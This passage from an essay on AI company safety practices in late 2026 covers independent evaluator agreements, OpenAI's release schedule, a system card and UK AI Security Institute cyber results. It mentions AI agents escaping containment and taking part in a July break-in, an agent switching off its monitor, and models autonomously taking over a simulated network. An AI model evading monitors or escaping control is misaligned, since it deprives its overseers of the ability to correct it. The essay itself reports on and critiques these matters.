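The vulnerabilities were a good reason to let outsiders inspect the companies, and both began to do so that autumn. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for including Transluce, which had been publicly reporting on OpenAI's stray agents only weeks earlier.

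It matters who decides what is confidential, because redactions could go beyond harmless details like a customer's name and remove a report's most important finding, such as how an agent switched off its monitor. The agreed scope also limits what the assessors can find, since the worst problem may be in a part of the company they weren't asked to examine. In July, the worst problem was in tests that OpenAI itself had not been monitoring.

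In September, Altman did not say who has to find a safety case convincing. The assessors partly fill that gap, since they can tell the public that they are not convinced. However, they cannot stop a training run or a release, and their work is not publicly known to have delayed any model. The arrangement takes some of OpenAI's staff time and may cause the company some embarrassment.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the pace of releases

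OpenAI's release dates show no slowdown after the interview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to two models, less than a week after training resumed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences. In November, OpenAI released a model for finding and fixing security flaws, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces, and then a new version of its flagship model.

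| Date of release or safety document | Model | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (update) | 34 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 19 |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | 4 |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | 6 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 12 |

The longest gap includes the second pause, but it also follows a flagship launch, when a company might release less anyway. OpenAI published safety documents for five sets of models in six weeks, while its chief executive was calling for a slower industry. Mowshowitz opened his review of the last of them, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, with "We have to stop meeting like this." Several of the later entries are updates or specialised models, so the table doesn't show that the frontier was advancing faster.

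A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both the company's internal use of the new models and their release to customers, which is sensible after the break-in at Hugging Face. It assesses the models for dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Its discussion of safeguards explains how the models might be misused, what safety training they received and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI also tested whether Terra would leave alone a honeypot, a weak point that testers plant to tempt the model.

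OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating in cybersecurity, the same rating it had given GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, backed that rating on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a typical cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July break-in, never took over the network.

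The institute switched off the models' safeguards, used no human defenders and, because of a setup mistake, gave the models more initial access than it had planned. The result therefore measures what the models can do, but is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. It is still worrying for containment, because an escaped GPT-6.2 Astra could do far more damage than the models that escaped in July. OpenAI has to improve its safeguards a great deal to keep the risk from rising.

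The second pause may have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a few days, but there is no visible sign that OpenAI held back the finished model for safety. The public also learned of the British results two weeks after OpenAI published its own. If OpenAI delayed a release until an outside test was finished, that would be a much clearer case of safety determining the schedule, and outsiders could measure what the company gave up by waiting.

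### The IPO

Altman had ruled out a share sale in 2026 without giving a later date for one, so by December his commitment covered only a few more weeks.

The market made the delay easy to maintain. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index full of technology companies, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Any company planning a sale worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have been tempted to wait, so the delay is even weaker evidence about safety than it was in September.

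### Altman's later remarks on risk

On Tuesday 15 September, the day Fortune published its transcript, Altman told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, at Dreamforce that "the world is right to be afraid". He was talking about the fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power over the economy and "push a worldview out on people", although the quote alone sounds like a comment on extinction, particularly in the week after Coxon's resignation. Constantin cites the BBC as calling Dreamforce Altman's first public appearance since Coxon's post spread, although Fortune had released the video of his interview three days earlier.

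The remark is consistent with the interview, in which Altman raised the same two dangers when he described to Shontell what America and China fear from each other. He named them to Senra in August and again to Benioff, and said the industry had to follow "a sort of narrow path" between them. Chief executives rarely say that the public should fear companies like their own, but the warning is also a useful argument against strict rules, which might leave only a few large companies able to build or use the best models.

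In October, Altman made his remark about accepting some "bad things" on Politico's *Decoded* podcast, after the interviewer asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He based his answer partly on people's freedom to use the technology, and said that shutting them out was another way for AI to go "horribly wrong".

This is harder to reconcile with the interview, where he said that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way". People who lose their savings to an AI-assisted scam have been harmed. The two statements are compatible if "the world" means humanity as a whole, which is probably what he meant, since he rejected catastrophic risks both times. But his emphasis had shifted from why OpenAI might have to stop, in September, to why governments should not restrict access too much, in October.

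Altman also told Politico how to tell the two kinds of risk apart, saying society should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand". Scams and ordinary hacking arguably meet that standard, because police and banks have dealt with both for decades. But OpenAI's own agents surprised the company in July and again in September. By Altman's standard, the world should not yet accept the risk from a model that can surprise its developers like that.
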